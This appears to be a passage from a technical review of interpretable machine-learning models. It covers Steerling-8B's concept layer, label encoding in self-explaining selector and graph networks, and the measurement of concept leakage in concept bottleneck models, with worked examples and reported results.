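Removing a patch lowers the class score s only if the patch's own score is above s, which is the weighted average of all the patch scores. Suppose 1,000 patches have equal weights and an average score of 3, and one patch has a score of 1. That patch contributes +0.001, so the heatmap would mark it as evidence for the class, but removing it would raise the class score by about 0.002.

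Proposition 1 has the same difficulty, because there too a softmax comes before the sum.

### A language model with named concepts

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the words and pieces of words that could fill a position in a text. Steerling-8B, a language model built by Madsen and colleagues, has about 100,000 classes. It uses fixed coefficients and no softmax over the concepts. It is a diffusion model, which starts from a block of masked positions and fills them in over several steps. At each position, its transformer layers produce a feature vector h. A concept layer splits h into three parts, and a linear output layer turns these into class scores.

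The concept layer has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, which it learns without labels. Small networks compute an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept, k_i for the named ones and u_j for the unnamed ones. Each concept also has a learned vector, K_i or U_j. Whatever these do not account for goes into a residual:

ε = h − Σ_i k_i K_i − Σ_j u_j U_j

If W_y is the output layer's vector for word y, the score of that word is

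s_y = Σ_i k_i (K_i·W_y) + Σ_j u_j (U_j·W_y) + ε·W_y

The coefficient K_i·W_y is the same for every text, like a concept weight in the Concept Transformer. The activations do not have to sum to one, so one can rise without forcing the others down. They still compete somewhat, because the final model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position.

Fixed coefficients make a concept's effects visible in advance, including unwanted ones. Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution from every word's score. Words about publishing became less likely, but words with negative coefficients, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", became more likely, so the researchers changed the method to subtract only positive contributions.

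Substituting the residual's definition into the sum of the three parts gives back h exactly. In the trained model, the concept layer therefore leaves the features unchanged, and the sum would be exact even if the concepts were random vectors. The same algebra would apply to any language model with a linear output layer. Changing an activation affects the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because a recomputed residual would cancel the change completely.

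Steerling-8B is distinctive because its training shifts the prediction from the residual to the concepts. One loss trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out. During training the model also drops the residual at random, at first with a probability of 0.1 and later 0.3, so it cannot depend on having it. To measure the result, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the named, unnamed and residual parts of each score and compute the share that comes from the two concept parts. They also measure how much the information in the named and unnamed parts overlaps, with less overlap being better.

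| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The high share from concepts is less informative than it looks. It combines named and unnamed concepts, so a share of 0.9 could consist of 0.1 from named concepts and 0.8 from concepts that nobody has described. Because the share is calculated from absolute sizes, it can also hide a large residual. If the named part is 10, the unnamed part is −9 and the residual is 1, the share from concepts is 0.95, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. Overlap also increases after instruction tuning, which makes the division between named and unnamed parts less clear.

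Removing the residual would raise the share to 1 by construction, as in FaCT. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but it lost so much capability that they kept the residual. An image classifier with 1,000 classes may need less from its concept layer than a language model does.

### What the concept layer costs at scale

To test whether adding the concept layer hurts larger models more, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models with and without it, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude. They then fitted a power law to the validation loss of the best model at each amount of compute. Adding concepts changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for ordinary models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. They conclude that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale.

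Madsen and colleagues do not believe that models with concepts really improve faster as computation increases, although the exponents, read literally, mean that they do. The number of concepts is the same at every size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The layer handicaps the smallest models, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper. The fits are therefore a weak basis for estimating how much concepts reduce a large model's performance, though they give no sign that the reduction grows with scale.

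Predictions from the small models were fairly close. One fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the actual loss was 2.72. Another predicted that concepts would supply 0.915 of the score, and they supplied 0.876 in the model after mid-training.

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the six other models averaged 57.8%. Among them, LLaMA 2 7B averaged 48.2%, LLaMA 3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%. Madsen and colleagues did not train a version of Steerling-8B without concepts, and the other models also differed in training data and methods, so these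 gaps do not isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

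## Explanations that encode an answer the network has already reached

In a classifier with an additive head, the encoder processes the whole input before attention weighs any concept, so it can determine the class first. The attention weights then only have to pass the answer to the last layer, which they can do through any concept with a suitable concept weight. This is label encoding, in which the explanation encodes an answer that the network reached from evidence the explanation does not show.

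Suppose a classifier sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and its encoder detects from the strokes whether a digit is odd without identifying the digit. For every odd digit, the encoder gives the concept "1" an attention weight of 0.91 and each of the other nine concepts 0.01. For every even digit, it gives the 0.91 to "2" instead. Each odd-digit concept has a weight of 4 for "odd" and 0 for "even", and each even-digit concept has the reverse. An image of a 7 then gets class scores of 3.8 for "odd" and 0.2 for "even", so the probability of "odd" is 0.97.

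The contributions add up exactly, and "1" supplies 3.64 of the 3.8 points, but the explanation that the digit is odd because it is a 1 is false. The image shows a 7, and the network didn't classify it as odd by identifying it as either a 1 or a 7. The sum correctly describes the last layer, but the network had already reached its answer before that layer.

A user would soon notice a classifier that gave "1" as the explanation for every odd digit. It would be harder to notice an encoder that detected parity first and then attended to the odd digit most like the image, because its explanation would usually name the right digit. Accuracy can't be used to detect this problem, since the digit classifier can be equally accurate without concept annotations.

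### A digit classified from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that label encoding happens in practice. They studied explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks out a few features, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy even when it could select only one pixel per image. The selector had recognised the digit and passed the answer to the predictor through the pixel's position.

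To confirm this, Jethani and colleagues trained another predictor on random sets of pixels, so that it could not learn the code. Given the pixels L2X selected, this predictor classified 11.4% of the digits correctly, little better than guessing. In the same test on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

They also proved that joint training rewards this behaviour. They assumed that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the training objective penalises every additional feature. Under these assumptions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. A digit image has 784 pixels, far more than are needed to encode ten digits.

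Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let v be the set of features that a method selects for an input, and a their values. The explanation encodes the label y if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(y | features v have values a, and the method selected v) ≠ P(y | features v have values a)

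In their example, a method displays a patient's height when bacterial pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it is not. Neither feature is evidence of pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is displayed.

### A theorem about self-explaining graph networks

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, proved a result of this kind for networks that classify graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A self-explaining graph network has two parts. The extractor e gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the high-scoring nodes form a subgraph. The classifier g then predicts the label from that subgraph:

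f(G) = g(e(G))

Designers train the two parts together and present the subgraph as the explanation. It seems faithful by design, because the classifier receives nothing else.

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the flaw with graphs of red and blue nodes, joined at random. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are unconnected and do not affect the label. A network can classify every graph correctly while giving only one of these two nodes as its explanation. Its extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. Its classifier outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. A user would conclude that the violet node made the graph positive. An equally accurate network could swap the two colours.

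Theorem 1 generalises the example. It makes four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the label.
- There is an anchor set, which contains one node for each class, and all of these nodes appear in every graph.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that each node's score is either 1 or a fixed baseline value.
- At least one node has a score of 1.

Under these assumptions, some extractor and classifier minimize the training objective, averaged over the data distribution, while showing only anchor nodes. The theorem covers five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN), several of which use attention to score nodes.

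The proof works because the objective rewards accuracy and, in most of these designs, small explanations. SMGNN, for instance, adds a penalty of λ times the share of nodes in the explanation. Suppose a graph has seven blue nodes, five red ones, the green one and the violet one. A network that shows only the violet node receives a penalty of λ/14, while one that shows all the red and blue nodes receives 12λ/14. If both classify perfectly, training favours the first, whose explanation is misleading.

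Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to larger subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. The misleading solution still does at least as well as the true explanation, provided the uninformative subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation. In CAL, whose objective does not penalize size, the misleading and true explanations do equally well.

### How often ordinary training produces them

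Theorem 1 shows that a misleading optimum exists, but training may not find it. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained three designs with their usual losses, choosing settings that encourage small explanations. One of the three, DIR, keeps a fixed share of each graph and falls outside the theorem. They tested each explanation by adding back parts of the remaining graph, in up to 50 ways, and rejected it if any addition changed the prediction. The table shows the share of explanations they rejected, with the network's accuracy in brackets. They did not test the two networks that had failed to learn their task.

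| Task | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 59.3% (100.0%) | 70.2% (98.0%) | 86.8% (98.9%) |
| Handwritten digits, as graphs | 2.4% (94.7%) | not tested (20.0%) | 99.5% (86.8%) |
| Molecules | 64.5% (80.6%) | not tested (53.5%) | 75.2% (77.9%) |
| Film-review sentences | 0.0% (84.0%) | 49.5% (82.5%) | 4.3% (83.0%) |

In seven of the ten networks tested, about half or more of the explanations failed. For example, SMGNN highlighted the background of digit images, and DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words in the reviews. Other networks gave sensible explanations, with GSAT highlighting the digits and SMGNN highlighting emotional words in the reviews. GSAT's 0.0% on the reviews means little, because it highlighted the entire sentence.

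These percentages are not rates of label encoding, because adding nodes can create an unusual graph whose prediction changes for that reason alone. The rejected explanations of molecules also often highlighted weakly informative atoms. The settings made label encoding more likely, too. On the red and blue nodes, DIR kept 1% of each graph instead of its usual 50%. The experiments do show that label encoding can arise unintentionally when the pressure for small explanations is strong. Several established faithfulness tests missed many of these cases.

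Azzolin and colleagues also found that developers can train such networks to show chosen, unrelated explanations with little drop in accuracy. When any loss trains attention towards a target, a low value is therefore evidence only that the attention matches the target, not that the network based its answer on the evidence marked by the target. This also applies to the explanation loss in the Concept Transformer, even though its targets are honest human annotations.

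### Random subgraphs and second passes

Other experiments on self-explaining graph networks also found explanations that omit the evidence. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested four designs on two molecular datasets and two synthetic ones. They compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. One design failed to learn the synthetic tasks, leaving 14 combinations of design and dataset.

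In 11 of the 14, keeping only the network's explanation changed the prediction less often than keeping only the random subgraph, but the exceptions are serious. One design, PIGNN+P, learned to distinguish perfectly between graphs containing a house shape and graphs containing a five-node ring. Keeping only its explanation changed 59% of the predictions, compared with 50% for a random subgraph. Removing the explanation changed 1%, compared with 50% for a random subgraph. The explanation probably left out the shape that determined the class.

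PIGNN+P classifies a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype-based explanations may be faithful only at the level of the prototypes, because the network does use them, but translating them into nodes and edges is inexact. Similarly, an additive concept head gives the exact contribution of each concept, but those contributions don't identify what in the photograph produced the relevance scores.

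Another way to test an explanation is to feed it back into the network. If the explanation contains all the evidence, the network should select the same parts again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the selection often changes, mostly in parts that the reference explanations mark as unimportant. They improved the explanations by fine-tuning the networks with a penalty on the difference between the two selections.

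A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. If only the green node remains, the red and blue counts tie at zero and the extractor's rule gives green again, so the second pass doesn't reveal the problem. The second pass does reveal it when only the violet node remains, because the same tie gives green instead of violet.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why these changes occur in four designs, one of them attention-based, on four datasets. A graph network scores an edge partly from its surroundings, which change when the network receives only the explanation. Tai and colleagues propose that training gives important edges a stable signal of their own, while many other edges depend on their neighbours.

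One design penalized large explanations, with the strength of the penalty varied. With weak penalties, accuracy was about 95–97% and the scores of important edges stayed stable. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 81%, and the scores of important edges could depend on their surroundings more than those of unimportant edges did.

Their remedy lowers each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed on the second pass. This brought the explanations closer to the reference explanations in all 16 combinations of design and dataset, by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of ranking. It took 4–6% more computation. But agreement with a reference explanation is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Results were mixed on whether the explanation alone preserved the prediction. For the attention-based design on one set of molecules, the share of changed predictions rose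 from 0.37% to 1.22%.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that weak penalties on size leave unnecessary parts in the explanations, so networks trained from different random seeds produce different explanations for the same graph.

### What carries over to additive concept heads

Theorem 1 applies to networks that select part of the input. A Concept Transformer weighs stored concepts instead, so the theorem does not cover it. Label encoding in a Concept Transformer is therefore supported by an argument rather than a proof.

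The concept vectors are the same for every image, so, like the green and violet nodes, they contain no information about the class on their own. The last layer receives information about the image only through the attention weights. Because the encoder and the concept weights train together, they can develop a shared code. A plain sum does not prevent this, because the classifier in Azzolin and colleagues' proof can be a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid.

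A network can also encode its answer this way when there are fewer concepts than classes. The bird classifier has 200 species and 95 part-level concepts, which form 4,465 pairs. The encoder could assign each species its own pair and split nearly all the attention equally between the two concepts. Suppose each concept has a weight of 20 for every species whose pair includes it and 0 for the rest. The correct species then scores about 20, species that share one of its concepts score about 10, and all others score about 0. The correct species gets a probability above 0.99, whatever the concepts are named. Training on species labels alone would reward this code as much as a solution based on real attributes.

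Concept annotations offer a protection that self-explaining graph networks usually lack. For an image of a 7, the parity detector that attends to "1" for every odd digit has an explanation loss of 1.81, because the annotation puts all the attention on "7". With the multiplier of 2 that Rigotti and colleagues used, this adds 3.6 to the total loss, while the classification error adds only 0.03. Parity alone cannot determine which odd digit should receive the attention, so a network with a low explanation loss on new images must have information about the digit itself.

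Bird annotations protect less well against this, because a bird's species largely determines its attributes. A network could recognise the species from anything in the photograph, including the water behind the bird, and then attend to the attributes that species usually has. If every photograph of a species had the same target, this strategy could reduce the explanation loss to almost nothing. It might also explain the Concept Transformer's errors on Brandt's cormorants. Concept scores produced this way would also have leakage, since they would carry information about the species beyond what the concepts' names imply.

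A network that generates a new linear model for each input can also encode the class in that model's parameters, as Jethani and colleagues point out. The Concept-Centric Transformer has the same weakness because its concept weights depend on the image. The fixed weights of the original Concept Transformer rule out this weakness.

The problem carries over from graph networks to concept-based image classifiers more easily than the tests for it do. A researcher can feed a subgraph back into a graph network because it is itself a graph, but can't feed a list of relevance scores into a network that takes photographs. To test whether the "black wing" score depends on the wing, the researcher has to change the photograph.

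### Training the parts separately or limiting the encoder

Jethani and colleagues proposed training the predictor on random sets of features, so that it cannot learn the selector's code. Their method, REAL-X, classified 93.8% of digits correctly. Accuracy was 86.7% when the independent predictor used the features REAL-X selected. Two radiologists ranked its explanations of chest X-rays well ahead of those from three jointly trained methods.

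Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X can still produce explanations that encode the answer. In their four-patch images, a colour determined whether the upper or lower animal photograph supplied the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour, so a user could not see why that animal mattered. Independent predictors also do not reliably detect encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that deliberately encoded ten-token explanations reached 83.7% accuracy on film reviews under this kind of test, high enough to escape detection.

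The equivalent for a concept head would be to train the encoder and attention on the annotations alone, freeze them, and then fit the concept weights. The classification loss could no longer train the encoder to use a code, but the encoder could still recognise the species first if that helped it predict the annotations.

Another approach is to train a second classifier to predict the label from whatever the explanation omits, and to penalise the extractor when that classifier succeeds. Azzolin and colleagues warn that this can fill explanations with redundant material, and point out that DIR includes a similar safeguard but still highlighted punctuation. Sharing one encoder between the extractor and the classifier is not enough either. GSAT does this, and many of its explanations still failed Azzolin and colleagues' test.

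Limiting what the encoder can combine addresses the problem more directly. In the example with coloured nodes, the extractor can use green and violet as a code only because it first counts the red and blue nodes. If each node's score depended on that node alone, the green node would have the same score in every graph and could not encode the answer.

An encoder that processes each image patch separately would have the same effect on part-level concepts. Rigotti and colleagues mention a patch-level convolutional network as a possible encoder, although their bird classifier uses an encoder that mixes the patches. With separate processing, a red belly in one patch could not increase the attention to "black wing" in another. Each class score would be an average of patch scores, each depending only on what its patch shows.

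This restriction limits label encoding but does not eliminate it. One patch may show a distinctive head or a stretch of water, and its attention weights could still encode the species that this suggests. Smaller patches contain less evidence but may be too small to show a wing. The restriction also does not help with whole-image concepts or with the digit task, where a single feature vector summarises the entire image.

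Processing each part of the input separately can also reduce accuracy when the class depends on how the parts relate. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's text experiments, the network that processed each word separately did clearly worse than the LSTM on the diabetes notes, but only slightly worse on film reviews.

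## Whether a concept score means what its name says

An additive head guarantees that the variable labeled "black wing" has the stated effect on a class score, but not that "black wing" is a good description of what the variable encodes. The variable may also carry information about the bird's species, for example. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". They have studied this problem mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are closely related to the Concept Transformer.

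### Effect and meaning

The "sports" variable of Madsen and colleagues, which also encodes gender, shows the difference. Suppose this variable in a language model is 0.9 for a text about men's football and 0.6 for one about women's football, and its weight for the word "he" is 2. It contributes 1.8 points to "he" in the first text and 1.2 in the second, and setting it to zero removes exactly those amounts. A user who reads that "sports" added 1.8 points gets the right number but a partly wrong reason, because 0.6 of those points come from the players' gender.

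Proposition 1 of Rigotti and colleagues concerns only the effect of zeroing a variable. Its proof holds for any concept weights, so the proposition does not depend on the names of the concepts or on λ, the multiplier of the explanation loss. If somebody swaps the labels "black wing" and "yellow forehead" in a trained classifier, the class scores and the effect of zeroing each variable stay the same, so the proposition still holds. The names affect the classifier only during training, through the annotations.

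The aPY experiments, which used five values of λ, show that accuracy depends little on the names. The dataset has 14,350 cropped photographs and 64 attributes, such as "tail" and "door". An object has about 20 of these attributes on average.

| λ | Error of attention against annotations | Classification loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.153 | 60.1% |
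| 1 | 0.086 | 0.153 | 61.3% |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.173 | 61.2% |

Proposition 1 applies equally to all five classifiers, although the error at λ = 5 is a quarter of the error at λ = 0. The classification loss, which also depends on how confident the classifier is, rose by about 18%. The results don't include the error for an uninformative pattern, such as equal attention to all 64 attributes, so it is hard to say how good an error of 0.060 is.

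A low error would not show that a concept score means what its name says, either. In one published mistake, the classifier labelled a bottle as a person, with "head", "torso", "skin" and "cloth" among the active attributes. Rigotti and colleagues point out that the label is consistent with the attributes. It would be just as consistent if the network had first mistaken the bottle for a person and then attended to attributes that people usually have. The same ambiguity arises in their successes, such as a photograph of a car where the classifier attended to "wheel" and "door", which the annotators had left out. It may have detected the wheel, or it may have recognised a car and attended to attributes that cars usually have.

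### How a concept score carries extra information

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concept scores, then uses a final layer to predict the class from them. If that layer is linear, the main difference from the Concept Transformer is that each concept usually has its own probability between 0 and 1, so the scores do not have to sum to 1. A user who sees that the model has missed a black wing can set that concept's score to 1 and recompute the prediction.

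Designers usually train the concept predictor with a concept loss, again weighted by a number λ. They can train the concept predictor and the final layer together or separately. A soft model passes the predicted concept probabilities to the final layer, while a hard model passes only zeros and ones.

Soft concept scores can encode more than whether the concept is present. Suppose a concept predictor gives "black wing" a score of 0.95 for scarlet tanagers and 0.75 for other birds with black wings. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor is right about the wings of all these birds. The final layer multiplies the score by 20, subtracts 17 and labels the bird a scarlet tanager if the result is positive. Scarlet tanagers get 2 and the others get −2, so the model separates them perfectly using a concept they share. If a user confirms that one of the other birds has black wings and sets its score to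 1, the result becomes 3, and the model labels it a scarlet tanager.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that pathologists assess in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers. If the input contains some sign of spread, the model can learn to encode it in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about spread.

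Leakage can also make up for a final layer that is too simple, which is a particular concern for additive heads. Suppose a class contains the birds that have exactly one of two concepts, A or B. No weighted sum of the true values can pick out this class, because either the sum for a bird with both concepts is too high or the sum for a bird with only one is too low. The scores in the next table allow a weighted sum to pick it out.

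| Concepts present | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | In the class (sum above 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A only | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | Yes |
| B only | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect, and the class score is a plain sum. But the encoder computes the combination itself and stores it in the scores. When B is absent, its score is 0.45 or 0, depending on whether A is present.

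Parisini and colleagues found this effect in experiments. On three synthetic datasets, they changed the class rule from a linear function of the concepts to a non-linear one. A linear layer that received the true concepts had 100% accuracy under the linear rules and 69–86% under the non-linear ones. When they trained soft models with a linear final layer at three values of λ, the models leaked more under the non-linear rule in seven of nine comparisons. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Many bird species probably differ in combinations of attributes rather than in single ones, so a plain sum may increase leakage even though it makes the last step readable.

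### Scrambling or correcting the concepts

One test for leakage is to make the concepts meaningless and see whether the model still works. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gave each training image the concept annotations of another image chosen at random, then retrained several models. The annotations contained no information about the image or its class, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing.

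On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, a hard model and Park's own model both reached 1.0%. Both use binary concepts, but Park's also learns which of them tend to occur together. A model that represents correlations between concepts differently reached 5.0%. The label-free concept bottleneck model replaces human annotations with similarities that CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, computes between a photograph and a concept's name. It reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% in a related experiment with the correct similarities. The names of its 892 concepts therefore contributed almost nothing to its accuracy, probably because 892 continuous numbers computed from a capable image network's features preserve enough information for a linear layer to find the class regardless of the names.

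Because the test retrains the model, it measures how much class information a design can pass through meaningless concepts. A model trained on correct annotations may pass less.

A second test is to replace a trained model's concept scores with the true values and compare its accuracy before and after. Accuracy should rise, or at least not fall. In Park's experiments it rose for every model except the label-free one, where it fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, replacing 50 of 143 concept scores raised a hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% and lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%.

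*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast on photographs of 25 bird species, using the attributes that annotators marked for each photograph.

| Concepts | Accuracy with the model's own concept scores | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated by people | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The label-free model is more than twice as accurate, but it loses nearly half of its accuracy when it receives the correct attributes. These results come from a single training run.

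A correction can lower accuracy by changing a concept's value or by discarding its exact score. Skirzyński and colleagues separated these effects using pictures of fictional robots, which a model sorts into two types by their body parts. They "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to present or absent, so no concept changed its value. With concepts written by a language model, the label-free model lost 7.8 points of accuracy on the corrected robots, whether the corrections used its own answers or the true values. With concepts labelled by CLIP, it lost 11.3 points with its own answers and 14.7 with the true values. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from discarding the exact scores.

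They conclude that the models rely on leakage, but the way they correct concepts could also explain part of the lost accuracy. To correct a concept in the label-free model, they set its score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Several extreme scores at once may form a combination that the final layer never received in training, which could also lower accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues regard poor results after concepts are corrected as a sure sign of leakage, but they warn that good results do not rule it out. Accuracy without correction is even less sensitive to leakage. The team trained two soft models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with λ set to 0.1 and 0.01, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the model with λ = 0.1 still made no errors, but the accuracy of the other fell by 67 points.

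### Measuring the information in the scores

Other measures estimate how much a concept score reveals about the class without changing the model. They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class y, and the mutual information I(c, y) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once c is known. Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage of concept i as

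CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the model's score and c_i is the true value. CTL is zero if the score says no more about the class than the concept itself does, and it cannot exceed one.

One of their synthetic tasks has two concepts, and the label is positive if at least one of them is present. Suppose each is present in half of the cases, independently of the other. Knowing the true value of concept 1 then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. Now suppose the model's score for concept 1 is 0.9 when concept 1 is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the score always gives the right value for concept 1, but the label is positive exactly when the score is above 0.25, so knowing the score removes all the uncertainty. The score's CTL is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The soft model they trained with λ = 0.01 behaved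 much like this, with scores for concept 1 distributed more like the label than like the concept.

A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares the information that two concepts' scores carry about each other with the information that their true values carry about each other. In the example, the concepts are independent, but a score of 0.4 for concept 1 shows that concept 2 is present.

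To check these measures, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the accuracy models lost when given the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 for CTL and between 0.41 and 0.86 for ICL. An older measure, based on training small networks to predict one concept from the score of another, had correlations between −0.06 and 0.82. It also gave clearly positive values for hard models, whose scores on the two new measures were close to zero.

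Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the class information in the scores that all the true concepts together do not supply:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's scores, then compare the two. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally followed that amount. However, they varied with the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although leakage cannot be negative.

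The two definitions can give very different results. In the task with two concepts, the true values determine the label, so the scores can't add any information about it and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero, but CTL for concept 1 is 0.62. This difference matters for the dataset of bird photographs, which is commonly prepared so that every bird of a species has the same attributes. Parisini and colleagues found that a final layer could then identify the species from the true attributes with 100% accuracy. On such data, the measure of Makonnen and colleagues would be close to zero even if the score for "black wing" encoded the species. CTL is better suited to testing whether a single concept score means what its name says.

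Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, instead compare how well two linear classifiers predict the class, one trained on the concepts' true values and the other on the model's scores. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first, and train both classifiers on the first concept, then on the first two, and so on. Weak concepts should predict the class poorly, so accurate prediction from their scores suggests leakage. The measure, LEAK, subtracts the true-value classifier's F1 score from the other's at each step, counts negative gaps as zero, averages the gaps, and divides by the largest possible average.

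With three concepts, the true values might give F1 scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the model's scores might give 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.3, 0.15 and 0, which average 0.15. The F1 scores from the true values average 0.5, so the average gap can be at most 0.5, and LEAK is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3.

Debole and colleagues applied this and other measures of concept quality to three designs that learn their concepts from models such as CLIP, using three datasets. They found that the labels from these models can differ considerably from those of experts, and that task accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality. In an illustration with celebrity photographs, the score for "young" also responds to the name of a basketball team on a shirt, which helps the model predict that the person is male.

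### When a leakage score is close to zero

A low score is a good sign only if the model uses its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four designs on the robot task, using a single training run of each design. The concept list was incomplete because it left out some foot shapes that appeared only in the test pictures.

| Design | How it predicts the class | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
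| Concept bottleneck model | From concept values | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | From a vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | From concepts that it represents as random variables | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | From the image, until a user corrects a concept | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either measure. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the class directly from the image, so it can do so without encoding extra class information in its concepts. Even if the concepts are free of this extra information, they do not explain the prediction.

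A positive score can mislead in the opposite direction. Madsen and colleagues remark that a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal features, shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. The same is true of mutual information. The ordinary concept bottleneck model has a CTL of 0.052, yet rounding its concept predictions to present or absent did not change its accuracy, so any leaked information it used must have been in the rounded values.

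### What reduces leakage, and at what cost

In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, training harder on the annotations by raising λ reduced leakage, but leakage levelled off above zero. At values of λ above about 10, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more. Raising λ also did not generally remove the leakage caused by missing concepts or an unsuitable final layer. The Concept Transformer's explanation loss works in the same way, so a higher λ should reduce its leakage without eliminating it, although the best value will differ because the two losses are not identical.

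This remedy depends on annotations, which are expensive. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label more than a trillion tokens of text. Model-generated labels are much cheaper than human ones, but the results of Debole and colleagues are a reason to check them against human judgement.

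Rounding the scores to zero or one removes the codes in the earlier examples, since 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1. Park's results suggest that rounding lowers accuracy only slightly when the rest of the model stays the same.

| Dataset | Soft model | Hard model | Park's model with binary concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

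Park's model more than recovers the loss by learning typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. Its explanation is still additive, because its expected class score is an exact sum over concepts. But that sum does not exactly determine the final probability, because the model averages probabilities over sampled sets of concepts.

Binary concepts reduce accuracy more when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model can no longer make up for the missing ones. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the bird attributes, the accuracy of a final layer trained on the true values fell from 100% to 84%.

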